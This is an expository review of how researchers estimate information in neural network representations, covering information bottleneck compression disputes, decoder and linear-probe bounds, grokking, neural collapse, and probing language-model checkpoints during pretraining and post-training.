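In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated how much information each layer of a small classifier held about the label, I(Y;Z), and about the whole input, I(X;Z), as the classifier trained. The label information rose in a short fitting phase, and then the input information fell over a long compression phase. They linked this compression to good generalisation, meaning that the network handles examples outside its training set well, and many arguments about information curves go back to that claim. Other researchers soon found that the fall in input information depended on the type of network and on the estimator, and the dispute led some of them to measure information with trained decoders instead.

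### Why the compression depended on the estimator

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a network of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and estimated information by sorting the outputs into bins and counting how many fell in each. In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe and colleagues found no compression with ReLU units, whose outputs are zero for negative inputs and have no upper limit.

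A single unit is enough to reproduce the difference. Suppose the input x is uniform between −1 and 1, the unit multiplies it by a weight w, and the bins are 0.2 wide. The binned estimates of I(X;Z), in bits, are:

| Weight w | tanh(wx) | max(0, wx) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.98 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 5.47 |

As the weight grows, the ReLU estimate only rises, while the tanh estimate rises and then falls because most outputs end up near −1 or 1, in the two outermost bins.

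The true I(X;Z) is infinite in all six cases. A tanh output determines x exactly, so it gives the first n binary digits of x for any n, and each digit adds one bit. The same holds for the ReLU unit when x is positive. As Geiger notes, treating the inputs as a fixed dataset instead usually makes I(X;Z) constant during training, so I(X;Z) can't show compression under either treatment of the inputs.

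Adding a little noise to the activations makes the mutual information finite, but its value then depends on how far apart the activations are relative to the noise. With 512 equally likely inputs, it is close to 9 bits if their activations are far apart, 2 bits if they form four tight clusters of equal size, and zero if they all coincide. In *Estimating Information Flow in Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld and colleagues traced compression to this kind of clustering. According to Geiger, they also argued that convolutional image networks cluster their inputs, but that binned estimates miss this because the layers have so many dimensions.

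Of the 20 studies in Geiger's table, five found no compression and nine had inconsistent results. The studies used different estimators, so their results are not directly comparable. Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it.

### The checkerboard task

A researcher can use a decoder to measure information about one property of the input, whose entropy is known and finite. Kleinman and colleagues did this with the cross-entropy bound, first on a decision task from neuroscience. In the task, a checkerboard of red and green squares appears between a red target and a green target, and the correct response is to reach towards the target that matches the checkerboard's dominant colour.

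The targets swap sides at random, so the correct direction is the exclusive-or of two bits, the dominant colour and the arrangement of the targets. A network needs the colour to compute the direction, but can discard the colour afterwards.

Kleinman and colleagues trained a network with five small layers to output the direction. At each epoch (one pass through the training data), they trained a small nonlinear decoder on each layer. By the end of training, the last layer provided roughly 1 bit of information about the direction and almost none about the colour. This layer had only three units, so they could also plot its activations, and the points for red and green checkerboards overlapped. The overlap supports the decoder's result, although very small differences would not be visible in the plot.

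Results were similar with 10 and 20 colours and a larger network. The last layer contained almost none of the 3.32 or 4.32 bits of colour information throughout training, so it had little to compress.

The result also depended on the starting weights. When Kleinman and colleagues trained the network for 20 epochs to report the colour and then switched to the direction, the colour information fell but a substantial amount remained. On average over eight random initialisations, longer pretraining on colour left more colour information and lowered test accuracy. Training therefore doesn't always remove information that the task no longer requires.

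### Even and odd image classes

The next experiments used CIFAR-10, whose ten image classes are numbered 0 to 9. Kleinman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell even-numbered classes from odd ones. This puts airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships in one group and cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks in the other, which makes little visual sense. The fine label, which names one of the ten classes, has 3.32 bits of entropy, and the even-odd label has 1 bit. A network that kept only what the task required would have 1 bit of information about the fine label.

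They measured how much information about each label a decoder could extract from the 512 activations of the last layer before the output. The decoder had two hidden layers, with 200 and 100 units. At each epoch, they trained it on 7,500 examples and tested it on 2,500. The even-odd information rose towards 1 bit. The fine-label information also rose early in training, even though the network never received the fine labels. Around epoch 100, the fine-label information fell until the decoder could extract no more about the fine label than the even-odd label provides.

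Fine-label information rose in every version of the experiment, but the later fall occurred only with some training settings:

| Setting | Values with a fall | Values without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size (examples per weight update) | 64, 128 | 256, 512, 1,024 |
| Initial learning rate (size of each update) | 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.001 |

Small batches and large learning rates make training noisier, and Kleinman and colleagues suggest that this noise leads the network to discard information it does not need. The timing may also reflect their learning rate schedule, which cut the rate by 3% each epoch, to about a twentieth of its initial value by epoch 100.

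Validation accuracy was slightly higher when the fine-label information fell (96.8%, with an initial learning rate of 0.05) than when it did not (95.8%, with 0.01). The learning rate could have caused this difference in other ways, and the paper mentions repeat runs only for the checkerboard task. A different network, All-CNN, showed a similar rise and fall on CIFAR-10 but kept a little of the extra information.

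### CIFAR-100 and pretraining on fine labels

CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes in 20 meaningful groups of five. Kleinman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the groups with the same settings as before. Information about the groups reached roughly 3.5 of a possible 4.32 bits. By the end of training, the decoder extracted little more information about the fine classes than about the groups. This time they saw no noticeable rise and fall.

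They suggest possible reasons. The settings may not have suited the task, the fine classes within a group are similar, and the dataset has only 500 training images per fine class. The decoder may also have been too weak. If it again had 7,500 training examples, it saw only about 75 images of each fine class and could have missed an early rise.

To test whether a network benefits from acquiring extra information and later discarding it, they trained the network on the 100 fine labels for 20 epochs and then switched to the 20 groups. The final accuracy on the groups was 85.6%, compared with 83.5% without this pretraining. They interpret the gain as evidence of such a benefit, but the fine labels also gave the network additional supervision, which could have raised accuracy by itself. On the checkerboard task, pretraining on the irrelevant variable had the opposite effect.

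### What the fall in fine-label information proves

Apart from sampling error, the peak of the CIFAR-10 curve is a lower bound on the information the last layer contained about the ten classes at that point in training. The curve falls later, but the information may not have decreased, because each point on the curve is only a lower bound.

A likely explanation is that the five classes in each group moved so close together that a small decoder trained on 7,500 examples could no longer separate them. One could test this by removing the average difference between the two groups, rescaling what remains, and training a stronger decoder on more examples. If that decoder could still distinguish birds from ships, for example, the information would still be present but harder to extract.

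Kleinman and colleagues describe their curve as consistent with the theory of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. The shapes are similar, but the original claim was about I(X;Z), while this experiment measured how much information about one label one type of decoder could extract. The experiment is good evidence that a distinction the network isn't trained to make can become easier to decode early in training and then harder.

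### What changes before grokking

Some small networks reach perfect training accuracy while their test accuracy is still near chance, and much later it rises sharply. Power and colleagues reported this pattern in 2022 and called it grokking. A standard example is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers a and b and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

Grokking on this task probably changes how easily the network or a decoder can extract the answer, without increasing mutual information. The 113 possible answers are equally common, so the label has 6.82 bits of entropy, and even a network with random weights probably preserves all of it.

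Kumar and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a transition between two kinds of learning. At first, the output layer fits the training examples while the network's internal features hardly change. Later, the features reorganise in a way that generalises. *Two Speeds of Learning* tests this account by dividing a network into an encoder, which produces the final representation, and a readout, the last linear layer. The experiments cover modular addition, combining two reorderings of five objects, and finding the parity of three hidden bits among 40. Each task used a simple feed-forward network and a transformer, with three random seeds.

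For these tasks, the evidence about the encoder comes mainly from a measure called the critical dimension. Researchers project the representation onto random subspaces of different sizes and check whether a linear boundary still separates the classes. The critical dimension is roughly the subspace size at which the classes are separable half the time, so a lower value means they are easier to separate. This measure can detect changes that probe accuracy misses. For example, if two classes differ along one direction and their spread grows along another, the best linear classifier remains equally accurate, but fewer random projections separate the classes.

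The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Before test accuracy began to rise, the critical dimension had already completed roughly 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples and 5% to 50% on test examples, depending on the task and network. The encoder was therefore improving during the apparent delay. In some cases, though, nearly all the improvement on test examples came later, so the results are stronger evidence against a strict version of Kumar's account than against a loose one. The parity transformer is weaker evidence because it showed grokking with only one of the three seeds.

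The paper measures how well the representation's geometry matches the labels, which indicates how quickly a linear readout could learn them. The match was better for training examples than for test examples. This gap was largest around the time training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank as test accuracy rose. It was much smaller in networks that learned the same tasks without grokking.

On this account, the encoder improves slowly while the readout quickly adapts to the training examples. Test accuracy can rise sharply without an equally sharp change in the representation, because an example counts as correct only once the correct answer scores highest, and many examples may reach that point within a short period.

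### Linear probes and a misleading case of grokking

Linear probes provide more direct evidence in an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An earlier study had produced grokking on MNIST by making the initial weights unusually large and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. *Two Speeds of Learning* repeated this with initial weights six times their normal size and fitted a linear probe to the final representation at each checkpoint.

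The probe's accuracy fell before the network's test accuracy rose, while the critical dimension increased, so early training was making the representation worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests the readout had overfitted. Final test accuracy was only about 80%.

With normal initial weights and 10,000 training images, the delay and the fall in probe accuracy both disappeared. The paper calls the original result spurious grokking because the training recipe had damaged the representation. The comparison changed both the initial weights and the number of images, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

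Probes also help explain epoch-wise double descent, in which test accuracy rises, falls and rises again during training. *Two Speeds of Learning* produced this pattern by giving some CIFAR-10 images wrong labels. When all the labels were correct, test accuracy did not fall. With the wrong labels, a linear probe's accuracy on the correct labels levelled off while the network's test accuracy fell, and it remained above the network's own. Much of the network's loss of accuracy therefore came from the readout. The representation also deteriorated by another measure, its critical dimension, which rose.

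In another test, the researchers froze the encoders of networks that had learned modular addition and trained linear probes on them to predict a − b instead of a + b. Late in training, probes on networks that had grokked were more accurate on new pairs than probes on networks that had learned without a delay. The paper does not explain why, and the two sets of networks also had different training settings.

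### Shrinking classes as an explanation

Late in training, the representations of training examples from the same class often move towards a single point, a pattern called neural collapse. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, argue that it explains both grokking and compression. They mainly measure the within-class variance V, the average squared distance between an example's representation and the mean of its class. They first divide all representations by the largest length that any input produces, so that V doesn't depend on their overall scale.

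A smaller V limits the number of errors on new examples. Let m be the distance from the mean of the correct class to the readout's boundary with another class, measured on the correct side. The probability that the wrong class gets the higher score is at most

V / (V + m²)

If m is 0.3, reducing V from 0.09 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 50% to 10%. With more than two classes, the overall limit is the sum of the limits for each wrong class.

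The argument about compression requires noise, because I(X;Z) would otherwise be infinite. Sakamoto and Sato add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the rescaled representation. The information about the input beyond what the label provides is then at most

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²) nats

The noise turns each representation into a Gaussian cloud. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between this cloud and one centred on the class mean is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ², and averaging over inputs gives the bound, V/(2σ²). With V equal to 0.01, the bound is 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) when σ is 0.1 and 50 nats when σ is 0.01. The choice of noise therefore determines the scale of the result, as in the earlier dispute.

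Sakamoto and Sato also analyse how long the shrinking takes. Under their assumptions, the training loss becomes small within a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The variance on the training set becomes small within a number proportional to 1/(λη), where λ is the weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights. If λ is 0.01 and other factors are similar, the second limit is about a hundred times the first. Both are upper limits, so they are consistent with the variance shrinking later than the loss but do not prove that it must.

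In the main experiment, a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images fitted the training set long before V fell. Test accuracy rose as V fell, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. The pattern held on average over five seeds and also appeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

However, the initial weights were eight times their normal size, and *Two Speeds of Learning* attributes spurious grokking to a nearly identical setup. The experiment may therefore show more about how a network recovers from poor initialization than about how grokking works in general. Sakamoto and Sato also leave out modular arithmetic, the original example of grokking, because they consider it closer to regression than to classification.

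Their other experiments support a weaker conclusion. A convolutional network on MNIST showed no grokking, and its classes were already compact when it first fitted the training set. In a small vision transformer, V did not follow test accuracy, but the ratio of within-class to between-class variance did. Compact classes probably help a network generalise when the class means are also far apart, but the experiments don't establish that collapse is necessary. Ting Han and colleagues argue that it isn't in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), which Sakamoto and Sato cite.

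Neural collapse would also explain the curve that Kleinman and colleagues found. If all even-numbered images move towards one point and all odd-numbered images towards another, the differences among the five classes in each group become small and hard to decode. Kleinman and colleagues did not measure the within-class variance, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Estimating information about the whole input

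An ordinary probe chooses from a list of classes, so it cannot predict an entire image. To estimate I(X;Z), researchers often train a second network to score how well an input and a representation match.

In the contrastive version, the scoring network receives one representation and K inputs, and must pick the input that produced the representation. The estimate is log2 K minus the cross-entropy of these choices. It is a lower bound on the mutual information in expectation, but it cannot exceed log2 K. With 1,024 inputs the maximum is 10 bits, while identifying one image among 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. Raising the maximum by one bit requires twice as many inputs. If the scoring network learns to match every pair throughout training, the estimate stays at its maximum even if the mutual information changes.

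A method called MINE instead trains the scoring network with the Donsker–Varadhan formula, introduced earlier. The estimate has no fixed maximum, but the formula's average over mismatched pairs depends heavily on rare pairs with very high scores. If the true information is 20 nats, only about one mismatched pair in 485 million may score that high. A sample of a million will probably contain none, so this average will be too small and the estimate too large. The formula is a lower bound only when both of its averages are exact.

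Recent work has tried to make these estimates more reliable by checking them or by simplifying the variables first. Liu and colleagues check their estimates against the accuracy bound described earlier, but this catches only estimates that are too low. Sakamoto and Sato compress each image to four numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code. They also reduce each representation to four numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then estimate entropies from the distances between neighbouring points.

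Their estimate of I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z) fell during training, and it fell earlier with stronger weight decay. A separate measure of statistical dependence, based on similarities between pairs of examples, changed in much the same way. Both measures also fell in a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 with normal initial weights. But some of the information estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The method estimates several entropies separately, and their errors do not cancel.

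Ustaomeroglu and colleagues and *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* also simplify the variables first. Exact calculations on the compressed variables would give lower bounds on the original mutual information, but a change between checkpoints may come from the compression. For example, if a researcher recomputes the four principal components at every checkpoint, the estimate can fall because information has moved into a fifth component.

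## What probes show in language models during pretraining

Language models are pretrained only to predict missing or upcoming text, without part-of-speech tags or topic labels. Researchers probe checkpoints to find out when such properties become easy to read from the activations. In most studies, grammar becomes easy to read early in pretraining. The results are harder to compare in bits because most studies publish accuracies or other task scores.

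### Early studies of ALBERT and RoBERTa

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trace this work to Saphra and Lopez (2019), who tracked an older, recurrent language model through training and could detect part of speech earlier in training than topic. Chiang and colleagues (2020) probed checkpoints of ALBERT. Their probe for semantic roles, which identify who did what to whom in a sentence, scored best near step 150,000 and declined afterwards. Liu and colleagues (2021) found that RoBERTa acquired linguistic knowledge before factual and commonsense knowledge.

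Converting an accuracy from these studies into a bound on mutual information would require the number of classes, the class frequencies and the number of independent test examples. Some probing tasks use F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the probe finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. No formula converts an F1 averaged over classes into bits, but the confusion matrix behind it would give I(Y;Ŷ), and the probe's losses on test examples would give the cross-entropy bound. Even if ALBERT's late drop on semantic roles were measured in bits, it might only mean that the roles had become harder for that probe to extract.

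### Nine properties in 290 copies of BERT

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed five training runs from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models trained for 2 million steps from different random initialisations. The first official checkpoint after initialisation was from step 20,000, when several scores were already close to their final values. They therefore repeated the start of training from the same initial weights, on similar data, and saved 29 early checkpoints per run. With the 29 official ones, this gave 58 checkpoints per run, or 290 in total.

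The probe was linear and read a weighted average of all layers. It learned the layer weights along with its own, so these weights also show how deep in the network each property was easiest to read. The scores on held-out data developed as follows:

| Property | How F1 changed during training |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic | Over 90% of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags | Similar, with more variation between seeds |
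| Grammatical dependencies, coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing) | Steepest rise between steps 1,000 and 10,000, level from about 100,000 |
| Named entities | Still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, inference (whether one sentence follows from another) | Early rise, then a small second one after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | Mostly near the 50% baseline, with a slight late rise |

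Splitting the scores by class helps explain the late gains. Probes for determiners and pronouns stopped improving early, while those for nouns and for the names of people and organisations kept improving. A language has far more names than pronouns, and a model probably represents names better after seeing more of them. The low question-answering scores may reflect the limits of a linear probe.

The untrained networks already scored above 60% for part of speech and coreference, probably because the probe memorised which words usually take which label. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also reported the length of the variational code, which encodes both the labels and the probe, as a percentage of its length for the untrained network. For part of speech, this percentage kept falling after F1 had levelled off, so the probe's predictions had become more confident or its weights simpler,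 even though it tagged few more words correctly.

The bound in bits is H(Y) minus the code length per label, so computing it from the percentage also requires that length for the untrained network. A fall to 50% raises the bound by 1 bit if the untrained network's code length was 2 bits, but by only 0.3 bits if it was 0.6 bits.

They also compared the directions that different probes use. A probe's weight vectors, one for each class, span a subspace of the activation space. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases for two such subspaces, the singular values of Q_Aᵀ Q_B are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction. If all the angles are 90°, every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

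Between successive checkpoints, the subspaces turned by about 45° during the steep phase and by 5° to 20° near the end, when F1 had almost stopped changing. A frozen probe could therefore lose accuracy even where the curve for refitted probes is flat. The early checkpoints are much closer together than the late ones, so these angles don't measure how fast the subspaces turned.

The angles between subspaces from different seeds were always above 80°. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically about 88° apart, so the subspaces of different runs were almost unrelated. The runs may still have learned the same things, since two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates. The depth at which a property was easiest to read varied little between seeds. Topic ended up in the lower layers, grammar in the middle, and sentiment and inference higher up, but this order didn't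 settle until about step 500,000.

The subspaces for part of speech and grammatical dependencies overlapped strongly, while the subspace for topic overlapped less with the others. The overlaps were strongest between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret as a period when related tasks share information. However, the pattern was already present before training, so some of it must come from the words and labels in the datasets.

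The main control was the untrained network. The study did not test whether the models used the information the probes found, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their results as correlational. They also fine-tuned whole models from a few of the checkpoints. For most tasks, the benefit of pretraining grew fastest between steps 1,000 and 20,000, about when the probe scores rose. This supports the timing found with the probes, but fine-tuning changes the network, so it doesn't show what information the original model used.

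### A synthetic language with a known ceiling

For real text, nobody knows how much information the preceding words contain about the next one. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoids this problem by using an artificial grammar. A hidden top symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands in the same way, and a third round of expansion produces the tokens. Every level has eight possible symbols. The network predicts the last token from all the others. In the test sentences, every symbol expands into three, so each sentence has 27 tokens.

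Groups can be ambiguous. If a sentence ends in a, b, c, the three tokens may form one group, or b and c may form a pair that happens to follow a. A network that uses only a and b cannot determine which rule applies. If it also detects that the three tokens before a form a group, then a, b and c almost certainly form one too.

Parley's formulas give the lowest loss that a network can reach with each amount of grammatical knowledge. A token from a group of three has on average 8 × 1/4 = 2 candidates once the two tokens before it are known, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Ambiguity between pairs and groups of three adds 0.75 bits. Knowing the rules of higher levels removes further candidates. If N candidates remain for the symbol one level up, the expected number for the token is

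1 + 7 × (16N − 1) / 511

The true token always remains possible. Each of the seven other tokens also remains possible if one of the 16N − 1 other allowed groups, out of 511, contains it in the right place. Starting from N = 2, this gives 1.42 candidates and then 1.30. The logarithms of these numbers approximate the remaining losses.

Parley fitted a separate softmax probe at every layer of four checkpoints, one for each stage of learning, and divided its cross-entropy by ln 8, so that a uniform guess scores 1. Multiplying this normalised loss by 3 gives bits. If the eight possible last tokens are equally common, H(Y) is 3 bits, and the share of H(Y) that the probe extracts is 1 minus the normalised loss. In general, the share is 1 − 3ℓ/H(Y), where ℓ is the normalised loss. A particular grammar uses some tokens a little more than others, but this probably lowers H(Y) by only a few hundredths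 of a bit. The expected values are:

| Training step | What the prediction uses | Normalised loss | Bound (bits) | Share of H(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | The two preceding tokens | 0.58 | 1.25 | 42% |
| 16,384 | The same, plus where the last group starts | 0.33 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 262,144 | The rules for the last nine tokens | 0.17 | 2.49 | 83% |
| 2,097,152 | The rules for the whole sentence | 0.13 | 2.62 | 87% |

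The network's own test loss fell in steps that matched these values. At the last checkpoint, probes on the upper layers also approached the lowest possible loss. The preceding tokens contain only about 2.62 bits about the last one, and by the data processing inequality no layer can contain more. The probe's bound there is therefore close to the true mutual information. It is rarely possible to verify this. At the first checkpoint, the true value could be anywhere between 1.25 and 2.62 bits. The injectivity theorem described earlier does not cover Parley's networks, because they use ReLU. If it did, the true value for the final layer would be about 2.62 bits throughout training.

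Parley also probed for the hidden symbols that each stage requires, using the activations at the last token of the group that a symbol produced. At step 16,384, a probe could identify the symbol that produced the second-to-last group but not the one that produced the third-to-last. A probe could identify that earlier symbol at the next stage. A symbol from the level above, which covers nine tokens, became identifiable only at the last stage.

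In networks with 6 or 12 layers, the top-level symbol became readable around the middle layers, and the loss of the last-token probe kept falling through the second half. Parley interprets this as an upward pass that works out the hidden structure, followed by a downward pass that uses it to refine the prediction. When all the training sentences had three-way branching, there was no ambiguity to resolve, and a three-layer network matched the best loss of each stage after the corresponding layer.

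These results come from a single grammar, and Parley reports no runs with other seeds, no control tasks and no interventions on the activations. The network must have used more context in the last two stages, because predictions from the two preceding tokens alone cannot reach a test loss that low. The second stage's loss is weaker evidence, because two tokens are enough to reach it when every sentence ends in a group of three, as all the test sentences do. A separate test, such as replacing one hidden symbol's activations with another's, would be needed to show whether the network obtains that context through the directions the probes found.

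### When a probe succeeds before the model can answer

A model can also contain information that it does not yet express in its answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell that someone has altered their activations. They gave OLMo 3, a model with public checkpoints, nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one sentence, and asked the model which sentence had changed. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

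The researchers used every passage nine times, with the change in a different sentence each time. The nine classes are therefore exactly balanced, and H(Y) is log2 9, or 3.17 bits. Fano's inequality converts the main accuracies for the 32-billion-parameter model as follows:

| Measurement | Accuracy | Accuracy bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, untrained network | 37.2% | 0.33 |
| Probe, after 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 2.99 |
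| Model's answer, after 8.4 billion tokens | 11.1% | 0 |
| Probe, released base model | 99.1% | 3.07 |
| Model's answer, released base model | 89.6% | 2.38 |

A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 11.3% on the untrained network, about the chance level of one in nine. The random weights already carried some readable information about the location. Most of the increase came very early in pretraining, long before the model's answers improved.

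These are averages over three sets of 40 passages each. The nine trials with the same passage are not independent, so a cautious error margin should be based on a sample size of 120 passages. Hoeffding's inequality then lowers the accuracy from 98.3% to roughly 87%, and the lower bound on mutual information from 2.99 to about 2.2 bits. The early rise is far too large to be sampling error.

The comparison slightly favours the probe, because each probe learned from 288 labelled trials while the model received no examples. A model that always gave the same digit would score exactly 11.1%, but a model that consistently confused some positions with others could get the same score, and its answers would contain information about the position. Rubin and colleagues saved only overall accuracies for this experiment, which are not enough to calculate the confusion matrix.

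The result also depends on the layer where the vector is added. The figures above come from adding a vector at layer 0 that is four times as long as a typical activation vector. When the vector was added at layer 6 of the released model, the probe was 83.1% accurate (2.01 bits) and the model's answers were 37.7% accurate (0.35 bits). Rubin and colleagues chose the main setting after seeing all the results, because it gave the released model its most accurate answers. They also scaled the vector to the size of each checkpoint's activations, but this does not guarantee that it disturbs every checkpoint equally.

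In a further experiment, Rubin and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and used three networks with random weights. When they added a vector eight times the typical length, a probe was 31.5% accurate just after the list and 21.5% accurate 256 tokens later, which correspond to 0.22 and 0.06 bits. Without an added vector, the accuracies were 11.5% and 10.9%. On the pretrained network, a probe was 14.3% accurate even without an added vector. Rubin and colleagues could not explain this, so they drew no conclusion about how pretraining changes the signal's spread.

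All the checkpoints come from one training run, so the three seeds vary the passages and added vectors but not the network. Rubin and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information the probe detects to produce its answers. They conclude that a correct answer may require only a simple trace of the change, and that it is weak evidence that a model can inspect its own computation in general.

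### Moving probes across post-training

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can change its answers without changing what a refitted probe finds. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on two kinds of judgment: whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and whether a statement is true. The scores are in d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two classes regardless of where it sets its threshold:

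d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a negative d′ means that the judge ranks the classes in the wrong order. Converting d′ to bits requires further assumptions. If the scores in two equally common classes are Gaussian with the same variance, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy and a bound of 0.11 bits, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to 84% accuracy and a bound of 0.37 bits.

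Laubrock's transfer deficit measures how much a probe loses when it moves between two checkpoints:

1. Standardise the activations of each checkpoint with its own means and standard deviations.
2. Fit a probe on one checkpoint and test it on held-out examples from the same checkpoint.
3. Apply the same probe to the other checkpoint, and subtract its d′ there from its d′ in step 2.
4. Repeat in the opposite direction and average the two losses.

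If a probe scores 2.0 on the checkpoint it was trained on and 1.2 on the other checkpoint, the deficit is 0.8. Because the probe is frozen, a large deficit shows that the direction separating the classes has moved, but the other checkpoint may still contain the information.

Authorship probes that read the tokens of the text itself had a small deficit after transfer, at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Many of these probes already had the highest score the test could register, which could hide a change. The results on short chat messages are more informative because the probes were below that limit, and the largest deficit was 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average deficit reached between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Refitted probes still worked at this position, but in four of the six model families they did worse on at least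 one set of texts after post-training.

Probes and the models' answers differed most on whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Refitted probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models. The answers of the Apertus base model had a d′ of −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, raised it to 4.54, the maximum for this test. The probe's score would have stayed at its maximum throughout.

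A probe fitted on simple statements and applied to negated ones scored −1.43 on the Apertus base model and 3.05 after fine-tuning. The base model's direction for truth apparently encoded whether the city and country in a statement belong together, regardless of whether the statement contained "not".

#### Testing what the answers depend on

Laubrock's controls included shuffled labels, which reduced the authorship probes to chance, and classifiers based on word counts. These classifiers separated the chat messages with a d′ of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for the probes, so the probes' success is weak evidence of what training added.

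Laubrock used activation patching to find where fine-tuning changed the answers, copying states from one version of a model into the other while it processed the same prompt. On summaries of textbook chapters, the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of 0.43. Replacing the states of the text at layer 16 with those of the fine-tuned version left d′ unchanged, but replacing the states of the question after the text lowered it to −0.42. From about the middle of the network onward, the positions after the text carried the effect of fine-tuning.

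In lower layers, the text states sometimes mattered too. For negated statements in OLMo 2, replacing the base model's layer 12 states for the statement with those from the fine-tuned model transferred 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning therefore changed both how this model represents the statement and how it forms the answer. Because these tests exchange whole states, they can locate a change that affects the answer, but they don't show that the model uses the particular direction a probe uses.

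A final experiment varied the training data. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts, using three seeds for each condition. The results on a separate set of newspaper texts were:

| Added judgments | Transfer deficit at the answer position | d′ of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Correct labels | 2.09 | 2.18 |
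| Random labels | 0.86 | −0.06 |

Training on random labels considerably changed the representation at the answer position but did not improve the answers. A transfer deficit therefore shows that the model's representation has changed, but does not predict whether its answers will improve.

### Estimating entropy without a probe

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, return to the claim of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby that networks first gain information about their targets and then compress their inputs. They trained no probe. For each checkpoint of OLMo 2, they ran 10,000 samples of web text through the model and estimated entropy in these steps:

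1. Scale every activation vector to length 1.
2. Measure its cosine with each of n random reference directions, and turn the cosines into probabilities with a softmax.
3. Average these probabilities over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the average.
4. Do the same separately for the tokens that share a label, such as the same current word, and average these entropies according to how common each label is.
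5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 3, average over layers and divide by log n.

The result estimates I(X;Z) when the label is the current token or short sequence, and I(Y;Z) when the label is the upcoming one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, both estimates rose at first. The estimate of I(X;Z) then fell slowly for most of pretraining, beginning around when the loss started to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, while the 1-billion-parameter model showed no lasting compression. Conklin and colleagues call the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) the model's optimality and regard values near 1 as close to the best possible compression. Across 47 open models, the correlation between this ratio and benchmark performance was 0.52.

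A probe gives only a lower bound on the information about the current token, and that bound can fall while the information stays constant, so a probe could not support the claim that models compress their inputs. Two probes could not establish the ratio either. If they gave bounds of 6 bits for the input and 3 for the output, the ratio of the bounds would be 0.5, but the true ratio would be 0.83 if the true values were 6 and 5, and 0.3 if they were 10 and 3.

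The entropy estimate does not establish these claims either. If OLMo 2 meets the conditions for injectivity, its activations identify the current token at every checkpoint, and the true I(X;Z) never falls. The estimate can still fall when vectors for different tokens point in more similar directions, because the softmax then assigns them similar probabilities. A linear probe might still separate those vectors perfectly. Conklin and colleagues say they estimate entropy relative to a particular sample of data and use it for comparisons. On that reading, the curve is evidence that the activations became more clustered at the resolution of the estimator.

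The line where the two quantities are equal is also not a strict limit when X is only the current token. Suppose a text consists of random bits, except that the third bit always repeats the first. After reading the second bit, a network could store only the first, so its state would contain 1 bit about the next token and none about the current one. The data processing inequality rules this out only when X is the whole preceding context.

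Longer sequences can also push the ratio toward 1 for any model. When most four-token sequences occur only once in the sample, most groups in step 4 contain a single vector, whether they come from the input or the output, so the two estimates approach the same number. Conklin and colleagues focus on shorter sequences and note that four-token sequences are sparse, but this effect may still contribute to their finding that representations of longer contexts are closer to optimal.

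Probes can support some of the other results, including the rise in information about the next token. Measuring this rise requires no additional classifier, because a language model's output layer is already a linear softmax classifier on its final activations. The entropy of the next token, H(Y), minus the model's loss on new text gives the cross-entropy lower bound on the information those activations carry about the next token. The loss curve therefore tracks how much of this information the output layer extracts.

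Conklin and colleagues also estimated how much information the activations contain about which of two answers human raters preferred, and this estimate correlated with benchmark performance at 0.76. A two-class probe could measure the same property in bits, up to a maximum of 1 bit when the two classes are equally common. It would need a control for simple cues such as answer length, and a correlation across models would still not show that any of them uses the information.
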